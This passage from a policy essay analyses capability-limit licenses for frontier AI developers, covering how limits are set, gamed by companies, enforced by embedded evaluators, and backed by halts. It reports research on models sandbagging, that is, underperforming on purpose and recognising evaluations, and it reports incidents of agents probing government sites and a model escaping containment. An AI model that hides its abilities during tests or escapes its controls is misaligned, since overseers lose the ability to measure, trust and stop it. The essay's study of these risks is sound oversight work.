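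The dangerous level is also uncertain. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) suggests working backwards from how much risk society will accept. Experts would trace how an AI ability could lead to harm and estimate the capability level at which the risk becomes too great. But Koessler et al. call current estimates of AI risk highly unreliable, and warn that a limit on risk can give companies a reason to produce low estimates. If experts put the danger for Tarn anywhere between 50 and 80 tasks, Tarn will prefer 80. Koessler et al. think regulators are the most legitimate people to decide what risk is acceptable, which is a good reason not to let the developer choose the number.

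Pressure to raise a limit grows as a developer gets close to it, because the developer can lose its lead if it has to halt. GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's capability index for about a year from March 2023, and no model since has led for much more than three months. A 90-day halt could therefore use up the longest lead any developer has had since GPT-4.

### What companies did with their own limits

The safety frameworks of AI companies are the best available evidence on whether limits hold under this pressure. All twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 had provisions for updates, so every company that promised to halt could change that promise.

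Some frameworks let a company relax its own rules in response to its rivals' actions. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release would increase the danger to everyone and limit how much its own safeguards could help. It promises to confirm first that the risk has changed, to announce the adjustment, and to remain more protective than the other developer.

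Anthropic went further in February 2026 and removed its commitments to pause unilaterally. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also said its capability thresholds were more ambiguous than it had expected, because it sometimes could not tell whether a model had passed one. Anthropic has issued four more versions of the policy since then, and the last three took effect on April 29, May 26 and July 8. It publishes a marked-up copy of each change. Frequent changes do not always weaken the rules, but a developer could not plan around a legal limit that changed so often, and the public could hardly follow it.

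Both of Anthropic's arguments have some force. A pause by one company does little good if its rivals overtake it, and a threshold that nobody can measure is a poor reason to stop work. Both arguments support binding every company to a limit that outsiders can measure. They also show why a voluntary limit is weakest when a company approaches it, since that is when keeping the promise starts to restrict the company's work.

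The record since February is mixed. On November 30, Anthropic postponed its next model by six weeks to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorized hacking. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January. Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote on the same day that in September their company had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost".

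Anthropic has also kept at least one promise early. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal, set in February, to build an internal method of finding ways around the company's biological and chemical weapons safeguards that was as good as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. The company aimed to finish by January 1, 2027, and did so on October 6. Finishing a research project tests a company's resolve less than stopping one, but it is evidence that such commitments are not only for show.

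In all these cases the company chose what to delay and for how long. Under an envelope license it could not make those choices or rewrite the limit. But the government would still hear Anthropic's argument about rivals. If the same limit applied to every domestic developer, that argument would apply only to developers abroad, who could continue.

Governments can also write rules that let companies move their limits. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted by METR, requires companies to define levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached. A company whose model reaches the top level can therefore comply by adding a new one above it.

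### Limits that change by rule

A regulator under pressure could protect itself by deciding in advance how the limit will change. The simplest rule is a schedule. Suppose the limit starts 5 points above a developer's best model on Anthropic's index and rises by 15 points a year, roughly the rate before the recent speed-up. A developer that improves by 29 points a year reaches the limit after 5/(29 − 15) = 0.36 years, or about 19 weeks. From then on, it can gain only 15 points a year.

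A gradual rise avoids the sudden jump that could follow a long halt. Researchers would keep finding better methods while the limit kept them from using those methods fully, and Larsen and colleagues warn that this unused progress would build up. In the example, up to 14 points a year could accumulate. Someone could steal the methods, or the developer could use them all at once if the government dropped the limit. The actual buildup would probably be smaller, because researchers would be working without the help of stronger models. Larsen and colleagues still think a slowdown can be worthwhile if the extra time does more good than the faster progress later does harm.

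A schedule's weakness is that the limit rises even if no one has learned to control stronger models. If the highest safe level is 30 points above the starting limit, the schedule reaches it in two years. It should stop there unless the regulator has approved better safeguards. That condition would bring back some of the pressure the schedule was meant to remove, but only once every two years.

An expiry date deals with outdated limits. In January 2026, a regulator that wanted a band to last a year would have made it 0.022 wide. After the February break, a developer would have used it up in about seven weeks, which would have been inconvenient but would at least have led to a review. The error in the safety margin would have been harder to notice. With tests every 14 days, the regulator would have allowed for growth of 0.0008 between tests, when the new rate required 0.006.

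An expiry date would force the regulator to redo both calculations, perhaps every three months. The license must specify what happens if the regulator is late. The date has little effect if the old limit continues, but stopping all work would penalize the developer for the regulator's delay. A reasonable compromise would let the developer keep using its approved models but not train stronger ones.

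The regulator could also tighten the limit automatically whenever progress speeds up. If Tarn gained 1.2 tasks a day instead of 0.6, the margin would grow to about 36 tasks and the limit would fall from 32 to 24. Tarn would then have to withdraw version 2, with 34 tasks, even if it had passed review and was already in use. The speed-up might not be real, however. The score rose by 12 between versions 1 and 2, but if each test used 100 new tasks, the 95 percent confidence interval for that rise would run from about 0 to 24.

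Testing more often would be better than lowering the limit. If Tarn improves twice as fast, the evaluator can test every 7 days instead of every 14, so the growth between tests stays at 8 tasks and the limit can stay at 32. A false alarm then leads to a few extra tests, and Tarn does not lose a model it has permission to use. The regulator would need to lower the limit only if the evaluator could not test often enough, or if new evidence showed that danger began at a lower level than it had thought.

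### Limits based on breakout time

Arms control suggests another way to choose the number. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran limited its centrifuges and enriched uranium so that it would need at least a year to produce enough material for one bomb. This period is called the breakout time. For AI, it would be the time a developer or thief needs to get from the limit to a dangerous level:

margin = rate of progress × breakout time

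The growth part of Tarn's margin already allows for a breakout time of 14 days, because Tarn could train that long without a test. If the regulator wanted 30 days, to also allow time to detect a violation and intervene, the growth part would rise to 18 tasks and the limit would fall to 23. Version 1, with 22 tasks, would only just pass.

Some supporters of an AI pause want the limit set two or three years of progress below the point where danger begins. At 29 points a year on Anthropic's index, two years of progress is 58 points. Suppose, for example, that danger began at 186, the score of Anthropic's November model. The limit would then be 128, about the level of GPT-4o. Companies would have to give up nearly every model released since 2024, and at least one supporter of the idea accepts that they might have to destroy their strongest models. Such a limit suits a long pause, because developers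 at today's frontier would be far above it from the first day.

Breakout times are also harder to calculate for AI than for uranium. Half the uranium for a bomb does not help anyone to enrich the other half, but a strong AI model can help to build a stronger one. If the rate of progress itself grows, the time needed to cover a distance *d* is

time = ln(1 + *g* × *d*/*r*) / *g*

where *r* is the present rate and *g* is how fast that rate grows. At a steady 29 points a year, a developer needs twelve months to gain 29 points. If the rate doubles every year (*g* = 0.69), it needs about nine. A thief with fewer chips would need longer, so the regulator would have to decide whose breakout time it was measuring.

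The idea is still useful for an envelope license over short periods. A regulator can work out how much a model could improve in the month it takes to discover a violation and stop the work, without having to predict two years of AI progress. But it has to know how quickly it can act and allow for that delay in the margin from the start.

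## Gaming the limit, and who checks

A safety margin allows for capability growth between tests and for chance errors in the score, but not for a developer that wants a low score. Companies usually tune their models to do well on benchmarks, because high scores attract customers. A capability limit reverses that incentive on the tests used to enforce it, since an accurate score above the limit could set a developer's work back by months.

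A licensee can comply on paper in four ways. It can choose or change the measure, test late or half-heartedly, move its progress into activities nobody measures, or wrongly classify a change as within the license. The best-documented examples come from banks and a nuclear plant, where investigators later examined the records.

### Changing the measure

In January 2012, a unit of JPMorgan broke its $95 million limit on value at risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should not exceed on 95 percent of trading days. Its trades also pushed the whole bank over a $125 million limit. At the end of the month, the unit switched to a new model, which cut its reported value at risk from $132 million to $66 million and ended the breach. The unit still held the risky trades, which went on to lose at least $6.2 billion, according to a US Senate subcommittee's 2013 report.

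The bank had started work on the new model before the breach, and staff thought the old one overstated the risk. But the bank's own investigation later found that a spreadsheet had divided by a sum instead of an average, which probably halved the measured volatility. In May the bank went back to the old model.

A regulator can prevent this by running the old and new measures side by side and adjusting the limit to match. If JPMorgan had cut the unit's limit in the same proportion as its reported risk, to about $48 million, the unit would still have exceeded it. Likewise, if one of Tarn's models solves 44 tasks on the old test and 22 on its replacement, a limit of 40 should become 20. An AI license needs such a rule because evaluators will have to replace test tasks regularly.

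Even with fixed data, the choice of method can decide the result. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic's benchmark scores are rising ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. If a license set the limit at 2, a developer that could pick its own method could defend a figure above or below it.

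In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not doubled the pace. Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement may have been Anthropic's honest view, since it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but readers could not tell how close the estimate was to 2.

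A limit expressed in words is even easier to game. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks Anthropic already appears to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects companies to change or work around a threshold when crossing it looks harmless. He also expects them to act on an obvious danger that their thresholds don't cover, so he doesn't think they would use the ambiguity only to avoid work.

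### Testing late or half-heartedly

Banks must hold capital to cover losses on their loans. From 2007, German banks could use their own estimates of how likely borrowers were to default, and lower estimates reduced the capital they needed. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2016), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, found that the share of loans that defaulted was 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher than the banks had predicted. The banks also charged more interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew the real risk.

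A developer that runs its own capability tests has a similar incentive, and its errors are harder to find. Loan defaults eventually show that a bank was too optimistic, but if no test reveals an AI model's dangerous ability, outsiders may learn of it only when someone misuses it.

Weak elicitation does not require a false statement. Suppose one of Tarn's models always solves 30 of the 100 research tasks, has a 10 percent chance per attempt on another 30, and never solves the other 40. With one attempt per task, it scores about 33. With ten attempts, its chance of solving each of the middle 30 rises to 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 percent, and it scores about 50. If the limit is 40, Tarn has to halt under the ten-attempt test but not under the one-attempt test.

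Allowing ten attempts is the fairer test if staff can easily recognize a good result, because they would run the model ten times and keep the best answer. A license should therefore specify the number of attempts, the time allowed and the tools, and match them to how the company uses its models.

Outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), from Apollo Research, a lab that studies deceptive AI, argues that such testing could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, a problem that arose much earlier in development.

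Regular tests are also predictable. If the evaluator tests a model in training every 14 days, Tarn can add its strongest improvements the day after a test and have almost two weeks before the next one. Random dates would prevent this, but would sometimes leave long gaps. With a 1 in 14 chance of a test each day, about 13 percent of gaps would exceed 28 days. Keeping the fixed tests and adding random ones would be better.

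### Progress outside the tests

A model that solves 38 research tasks alone might solve 50 when staff run twenty copies of it as a team with a shared notebook. If the license covers only the model, Tarn can keep improving the team. The evaluator should test the whole system that staff use.

Companies can also move work elsewhere to get around a limit. AI Futures Project considered this problem while designing a rule that would reserve most of a company's computing power for customers. An outside firm could use the company's models to generate training data and send the best results back, or the company could train on records of its customers' use. The group would ban both practices.

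It also expects regulators to struggle to separate safety research from capability research, because most projects will probably involve both. It proposes making companies publish their safety work. A company that hid capability research in that work would pay for the computing power but share the benefit with its competitors.

These tricks work less well against a capability limit than against a rule about computing power. Training data from a contractor raises the next model's score just as Tarn's own data would, so the evaluator does not need to know where the data came from. But the limit fails if the stronger model stays outside the license, for instance at a foreign subsidiary.

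### Calling a change minor

10 CFR 50.59 is the federal rule on changes that nuclear plants may make without prior approval. The operator checks each change against a list of criteria, such as whether it would more than minimally increase the frequency of accidents, and must request a license amendment if any criterion applies. Southern California Edison used this rule to replace the four steam generators at its San Onofre plant in 2010 and 2011, for about $670 million. The company treated the new generators as close replacements, although each had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350, among other differences.

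One of the tubes leaked on January 31, 2012, after less than a year in service, and inspectors found wear in more than 3,000 others. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) found that the manufacturer's computer model had underestimated the speed of steam and water inside the generators by a factor of three to four. Edison closed the plant permanently in June 2013.

Edison followed a procedure and kept records, and NRC inspectors looked at its analysis in 2009. In 2014, the NRC's inspector general concluded that the inspectors had missed an opportunity to find weaknesses in the analysis. A full review might also have missed the fault, because the reviewers could have relied on the same faulty calculation.

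AI companies already decide whether new models fall under old approvals. METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, which Anthropic said would also hold for future models within a specified scope. Anthropic has to judge whether each later model fits that scope. Under a license, a developer facing a long review would have a strong reason to decide that its new model fell within the license's scope.

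An envelope license makes it harder to pass off a major change as a minor one, because the decision depends on a test score rather than the developer's description of the change. Tarn has to test every saved version, even after what it calls a bug fix. It could still connect an approved model to a powerful new tool and claim that nothing had changed.

A complete log would let the evaluator check such claims. If Tarn labeled 100 changes in a year as too small to test, and five of those labels were wrong, a random check of 20 changes would include at least one of the five 68 percent of the time, and a check of 40 would include one 93 percent of the time.

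### Models that underperform on their own

A model might also hold back when its developer wants an accurate score. The term "sandbagging" covers both this and underperformance that the developer deliberately causes, but the remedies differ because an honest developer will help catch its own model.

*Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke et al., 2024) found that some models gave worse answers to arithmetic questions after reading that a high score would lead the developer to remove the ability. The researchers set up that situation for an experiment, but an envelope license would create a similar one in real life. A high score would lead to a halt, and because the rule would be public, later models' training data would probably include it.

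To hold back only during tests, a model has to recognize them. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models could tell tests from real use. Given one example of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. Developers have since released much stronger models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint research with OpenAI that found models behave differently when they are aware of evaluation and oversight, and can increasingly favor what a grader wants over what users ask for as reinforcement learning continues.

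A model that recognizes a test may behave better without scoring lower, which distorts safety tests more than capability tests. There is much less evidence that models hide abilities outside experiments designed to bring out that behavior. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) judged GPT-5 unlikely to be deliberately underperforming, based partly on an AI system's review of the model's written reasoning. That check is weaker for GPT-6 Astra, which has more control over what it writes in its reasoning.

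### Tests that are harder to game

A developer that knows the test tasks can weaken its model on those tasks alone and still sell a strong product. If the tasks are secret, it has to weaken the model at AI research in general, which its own researchers would notice. AI Futures Project recommends including some private benchmarks for this reason.

The tests become less secret over time if they run on the developer's computers, where staff could record the questions. Tarn's 26 versions a year would give them many chances. The evaluator needs a steady supply of new tasks, or a secure system whose logs the developer can't read. Secret tasks are also less useful against a model that performs below its ability on anything that looks like a test.

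Another check is to train a copy of the model on the task and then test it again. A model that lacks an ability usually needs a lot of training to gain it, while one that is hiding the ability may need very little. Taylor and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and a second team could not reliably tell which. Training restored the full performance of the underperforming models, even when it used only one correct example.

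Training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. A regulator does not need such proof to enforce a limit. If a little training raises a model's score from 34 tasks to 50, Tarn's staff or a thief could train it the same way, so the regulator should use the higher score when applying the license limit.

This check takes more work as the tasks get harder, because someone has to write correct examples. A model might also avoid its best answers during the extra training, which would leave the evaluator with little to reinforce. AI Futures Project suggests that automated auditors could also read a company's AI research for signs that someone had trained a model to underperform. This could expose a dishonest developer, but only if the auditors had access to nearly all of its research.

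Using several measures makes odd results easier to spot. If Tarn's pretraining loss and general index keep improving while its research score stays at 39, the evaluator should ask why.

A run of scores just under the limit is suspicious even without other measures. Suppose a model solves 39 out of 100 tasks on average, the limit is 40, and every test uses 100 new tasks. The standard error is about 5 tasks, so without manipulation a score would fall in the range from 38 to 40 only about 24 percent of the time. Five such scores in a row would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times.

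### METR's access at Anthropic

Most of these checks need an outsider with access to the company's systems. In October 2026, Anthropic brought six METR employees into its offices and gave them company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR will publish its results and that Anthropic cannot veto them. The company can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

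Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under earlier terms that let Anthropic veto a review or redact any part of it. They report that Anthropic made no redactions and that its comments did not change their conclusions.

Redactions had a much greater effect on METR's assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that redactions had affected its findings, and described the missing evidence as far as it was allowed. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic.

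The UK Parliament has also had trouble getting the missing evidence. On December 4, Anthropic declined to give the House of Commons business committee an unredacted copy. The committee's chair asked the same day for one in confidence by December 11. Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepts that commercial secrets can justify not publishing the evidence, but not withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential. That distinction is sound, and under an envelope license the regulator should automatically receive every evaluator's full report.

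In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the blogger SE Gyges doubts that METR can check Anthropic at all, arguing that it has too few staff, too little independence, and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

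Gyges wrote this in September, before Anthropic announced that it would give up its veto, but most of the criticism still applies. A law could make access permanent, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes embedded evaluators as one of five principles for legislation. The social ties would be harder to remove, because few people outside this small community know how to test frontier models. A regulator could reduce the problem by choosing the evaluators itself and rotating them between companies.

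### OpenAI's four assessors

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes many of the terms, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's own terms in detail.

| Assessor | Subject | Notable restriction |
|---|---|---|
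| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, studied by six people over four months | Can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Works within one run and the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behavior, studied over six weeks | Cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
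| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to help monitor and debug training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI may ask Apollo and Transluce to redact confidential information. Apollo says that OpenAI cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable, and both organizations can explain publicly how redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI approves Transluce's embedded staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish a record of those requests and send its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

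OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that such assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz considers the program a real step forward with credible partners, but not what Altman promised.

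The four initial assessments concern alignment and safeguards, and none is meant to determine whether a model has crossed a capability limit. For an envelope license, that is a bigger gap than access to Slack. METR's study at Anthropic did cover capability, but Brinsa reports that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models. Tarn's evaluator would have to test each version directly.

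Transluce's publishing restriction would also be a serious problem if it applied to reports to a regulator, because the first model to cross the capability limit is likely to be one that only staff can use.

### Employees who speak up

Employees are the most likely to know that someone has weakened a test. AI Futures Project thinks that protecting and interviewing whistleblowers might be enough to enforce a rule on computing power if the government were willing to impose harsh penalties, though it would still prefer to have auditors.

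A dispute at OpenAI has raised doubts about how freely staff can speak to evaluators. According to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company announced on October 9 that it had fired safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. The researchers reject that account and say OpenAI put its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with the evaluator METR. OpenAI says the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

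Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI may have had a legitimate reason to protect its secrets, but it also decided whether contact with an outside evaluator amounted to misconduct. The three said they feared that communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety. If so, the next evaluator will hear less from staff, whether or not the firings were justified.

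OpenAI's new program does not remove that worry. NPR reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts it without the company's advance approval. This protects secrets, but OpenAI also learns who wanted to talk. A license could instead let any employee speak to the evaluator in confidence about tests and model capabilities. The regulator, not the employer, should then decide whether someone has disclosed too much.

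### What the checks catch

| Form of gaming | Most useful check | What may still get through | Exposure of case-by-case review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing or changing the measure | Running old and new tests side by side | A measure that was poor from the start | Lower, if reviewers can ask for other evidence |
| Late or weak testing | Random tests by an outsider, and training a copy | Abilities that nobody knows how to bring out | About the same |
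| Progress outside the tests | Testing the whole system, and reports from staff | Work at an unlicensed company | About the same |
| Calling a change minor | A complete log with random checks | Honest mistakes, as may have happened at San Onofre | Higher, because the label decides whether a review happens |
| Underperformance by the model | Training a copy, and comparing several measures | A model that also holds back during training | About the same, though no published score triggers a halt |

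Checks by outside evaluators should work best against a developer that deliberately tests its models badly, because the evaluator can run the tests properly. They are weaker against mistakes that evaluators and developers share. If neither knows a better way to use a model, the evaluator will underestimate it too.

Case-by-case review has an advantage when the evidence is poor. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR found the weaknesses in Anthropic's February staff survey by examining the company's argument closely, and it had answers to more than two dozen questions from an earlier review. An evaluator who only compared a score with a limit would have had no reason to ask those questions.

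That advantage grows as tests become too easy. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) says that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research were already too easy by August. If the same happened to one of Tarn's tests, the developer could argue that the limit no longer meant anything, and the regulator would have to examine the model itself.

An envelope license makes it easier to decide where to look for gaming. If the limit is 40, a developer gains little by hiding ability in a model that would score 15, but a lot in one that would score 42. The evaluator can run routine tests on most versions and save expensive checks, such as training a copy of the model, for those within about 10 tasks of the limit. It should also run the expensive checks on a few randomly chosen low-scoring versions, because a developer that games the test well enough can make a model score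 far below the limit.

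## Stopping at the limit and restarting

A score above the limit can lead to a higher limit, a return to older models or an indefinite halt. A developer can suspend a training run within hours, but restarting requires evidence that continuing with a stronger model would be safe, and it is unclear whether anyone can produce that evidence yet.

### From test score to decision

Tarn's version 3 solved 47 of 100 research tasks, and its limit was 40. A test of that size leaves a 95 percent confidence interval from about 37 to 57, so the model could still be within the limit. The evaluator needs a larger test to find out. With the 30-day review from the earlier example, the sequence could look like this:

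| Day | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | Test result | Version 3 scores 47. Tarn suspends its training and does not let staff use it |
| 43 | Notice | Tarn and the evaluator separately inform the regulator |
| 47 | Confirmation | Version 3 solves 46 percent of 400 new tasks, with an interval from 41 to 51 |
| 47 | Full halt | From now on, only the regulator can lift the suspension |
| 61 | Investigation | Tarn and the evaluator report why the model improved so fast and whether any copy left the training cluster |
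| 72 | Decision | The regulator raises the limit, refuses, or permits only some uses |

Notice comes before confirmation so that the developer cannot quietly retest until it gets a better result. A model that can solve 44 percent of such tasks has a 24 percent chance of scoring 40 or lower on a 100-task test. If Tarn could take three more tests and keep the lowest score, it would have a 56 percent chance of passing. The evaluator should therefore combine all the results.

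Quick confirmation also greatly reduces the time lost to false alarms. In the earlier example of five noisy limits, a developer facing 90-day stops completed 11 versions a year. If confirmation took five days and caught every false alarm, the developer could complete 24.

### The delay before a halt

A model in training keeps improving until someone stops it. Suppose that a test takes two days to run, confirmation takes five more, and Tarn needs one day to stop the work. If Tarn waits for confirmation, up to 22 days can pass between the crossing and the halt. The limit of 32 tasks worked out earlier allowed only for the 14 days between tests, so it has to fall further. The danger level of 60, less the earlier allowances for measurement error (8.1 tasks) and later gains (11), leaves 40.9. Subtracting the growth during the delay and rounding down gives the highest safe limit:

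| Rule | Longest delay | Growth during the delay | Highest safe limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests every 14 days, halt after confirmation | 22 days | 13.1 tasks | 27 |
| Tests every 14 days, halt on the first high score | 17 days | 10.1 tasks | 30 |
| Tests every 3 days, halt on the first high score | 6 days | 3.6 tasks | 37 |

A model can also exceed the limit after it enters use. Version 2 passed its test with 34 tasks, and staff began to use it on day 21. Suppose they connect it to a new research tool on day 25, and it can then solve 45. Tarn's license requires a test before internal use but none afterward, so version 2 could stay in use above the limit for months. In that time, it could write much of the code and training data for version 3.

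Halting a model that has crossed the capability limit does not undo the work it has already done. The license should require regular retests of models in use and a log of what each model has produced. When a model crosses the limit, the evaluator could use its log to find and test every other model that has learned from its output.

### What stops and what continues

The halt should cover everything that makes the model stronger or spreads its effects, while leaving room to study it.

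| Activity | After a confirmed crossing |
|---|---|
| Further training of the model | Stops |
| Use by staff, including for AI research | Stops |
| Training other models on its output | Stops |
| Public release | Stops, or does not begin |
| Safety testing of the model | Continues on isolated computers |
| Protecting the model from theft | Continues, with tighter security |
| Use of older, approved models | Continues, unless the same cause affects them |

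Safety testing is the hardest exception to define because it means running the model that has just crossed the limit. Researchers may also need to train it a little, for instance to check whether it has a hidden ability. The evaluator should approve each project and delete any improved copy afterwards, or a developer could keep improving the model and call it safety research.

A company can continue safety work during a pause in training. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training efforts in August 2026 and moved resources to safety. OpenAI could do this because it chose what to pause. A license that stopped all use of the company's computers would also stop the work most likely to justify a restart.

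### Automatic and discretionary halts

A test score alone triggers an automatic halt, whereas a discretionary halt requires someone to decide that the evidence is serious enough. A discretionary halt is slower and easier to influence, but it can respond to dangers that no test covers.

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were all discretionary. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on August 7 the company said it "cannot rule out" that its upcoming Astra model had critical cyber capabilities, and that it paused some work and slowed the model's development. The attack on Hugging Face may also have contributed to the decision. OpenAI acted when it only suspected that Astra had crossed the critical threshold, but it released the model within days of confirming this. Under an envelope license, confirmation would have prolonged the pause.

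In late September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models hours after disclosing that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) counts this as the company's second halt in three months. A limit on capability scores might have missed both incidents, because they were failures of control that could have happened with a model within its limits. So a license needs both an automatic halt when a model scores above the limit and a power to order a halt after a serious incident.

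A capability limit works only if the developer can stop when a model reaches it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed in an incident that began on September 20, when a model escaped from a restricted training environment. A license should require the developer to rehearse a halt in front of the evaluator before it needs one.

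### Reactor safety limits

Nuclear power offers the clearest legal precedent. eCFR's *§ 50.36 Technical specifications* (10 CFR 50.36) requires every US reactor license to include safety limits on variables that matter for containing radioactivity. If a reactor exceeds one, the operator must shut it down, notify the NRC, investigate the cause and record how it will prevent a repeat. The operator may not restart the reactor until the NRC authorizes it. The rule sets no deadline for the NRC's answer, so the reactor stays off if the agency is slow or unconvinced.

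Automatic protective devices must correct a problem before a reactor reaches a safety limit, so reactors should rarely reach one. An AI developer could similarly program its training system to pause for a closer test at a score of 36 when the legal limit is 40. The developer would then seldom face a halt that only the regulator could end.

The same regulation requires plants that reprocess nuclear fuel to shut down the affected process after exceeding a limit, unless the license prescribes another correction or the shutdown would make things less safe. A similar exception would be useful if an AI company were using a model to defend its network when a test showed that the model had crossed a limit. The company should first switch to an older model, within a fixed number of hours, so that the halt does not leave the network undefended.

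The NRC has used its power to keep reactors closed. *NRC's Oversight of Nuclear Power Plants* (1997), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, describes three plants, Millstone, Salem and Cooper, that could not restart without the NRC's approval. Their operators had shut them down over safety problems, many of them long-standing at Millstone and Salem. The report does not describe any of the three as having exceeded a safety limit, so they are better evidence of the NRC's control over restarts than of how this particular rule works.

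A reactor's limits come from a detailed safety analysis. In an example from NRC training material, if the analysis assumes a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, that figure becomes the limit. Limits are harder to set for AI because nobody can yet similarly calculate the score at which a model becomes dangerous.

A nuclear reactor restarts under its old limit, so the operator only has to show that it has fixed the fault and that the pressure will stay below 1,325 psi. A frontier developer usually wants permission to go beyond its old limit, so it has to make a new case for a more capable model.

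### EcoHealth's tenfold limit

A research grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a US nonprofit that studied emerging diseases, came closer to an envelope license. The grant allowed experiments without a special review as long as a measured result stayed below a limit. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded the grant in May 2014, and part of the work took place at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China.

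In October 2014, the US government paused funding for experiments likely to make certain viruses more dangerous or more contagious. In 2016, NIH asked EcoHealth whether the pause applied to its plan to combine parts of different coronaviruses. EcoHealth thought it highly unlikely that the new viruses would cause disease, and offered to stop work on any that grew much better than expected. NIH agreed that the pause did not apply, but it set a growth limit of ten times (one "log") that of the parent virus. If a new virus exceeded that limit, EcoHealth "must stop all experiments with these viruses" and send NIH the data.

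The duty later became less clear. According to the *Action Referral Memorandum* (2024) from HHS, the health department that oversees NIH, the clause appeared in the November 2016 grant notice, but NIH mistakenly left it out of the 2017 notice. The 2018 version required EcoHealth to notify NIH immediately and warned that further research might need review, but it no longer ordered a stop. HHS nevertheless treated the condition as binding throughout.

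NIH found the possible crossing in EcoHealth's progress report for June 2018 to May 2019. The report was due by the end of September 2019 and arrived on August 3, 2021, eleven days after NIH asked for it. NIH concluded that one of the combined viruses had exceeded the tenfold limit. According to The Intercept (2023), mice infected with that virus became sicker than those infected with the natural virus. NIH and prominent scientists have said these experiments could not have caused the Covid-19 pandemic because the viruses were too distantly related to SARS-CoV-2.

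HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023) criticized both sides. NIH's own rules required it to chase a missing report within 30 days, and it took almost two years. The auditors did not judge the science. EcoHealth disputed several of the findings:

| Issue | EcoHealth's defense | Official response |
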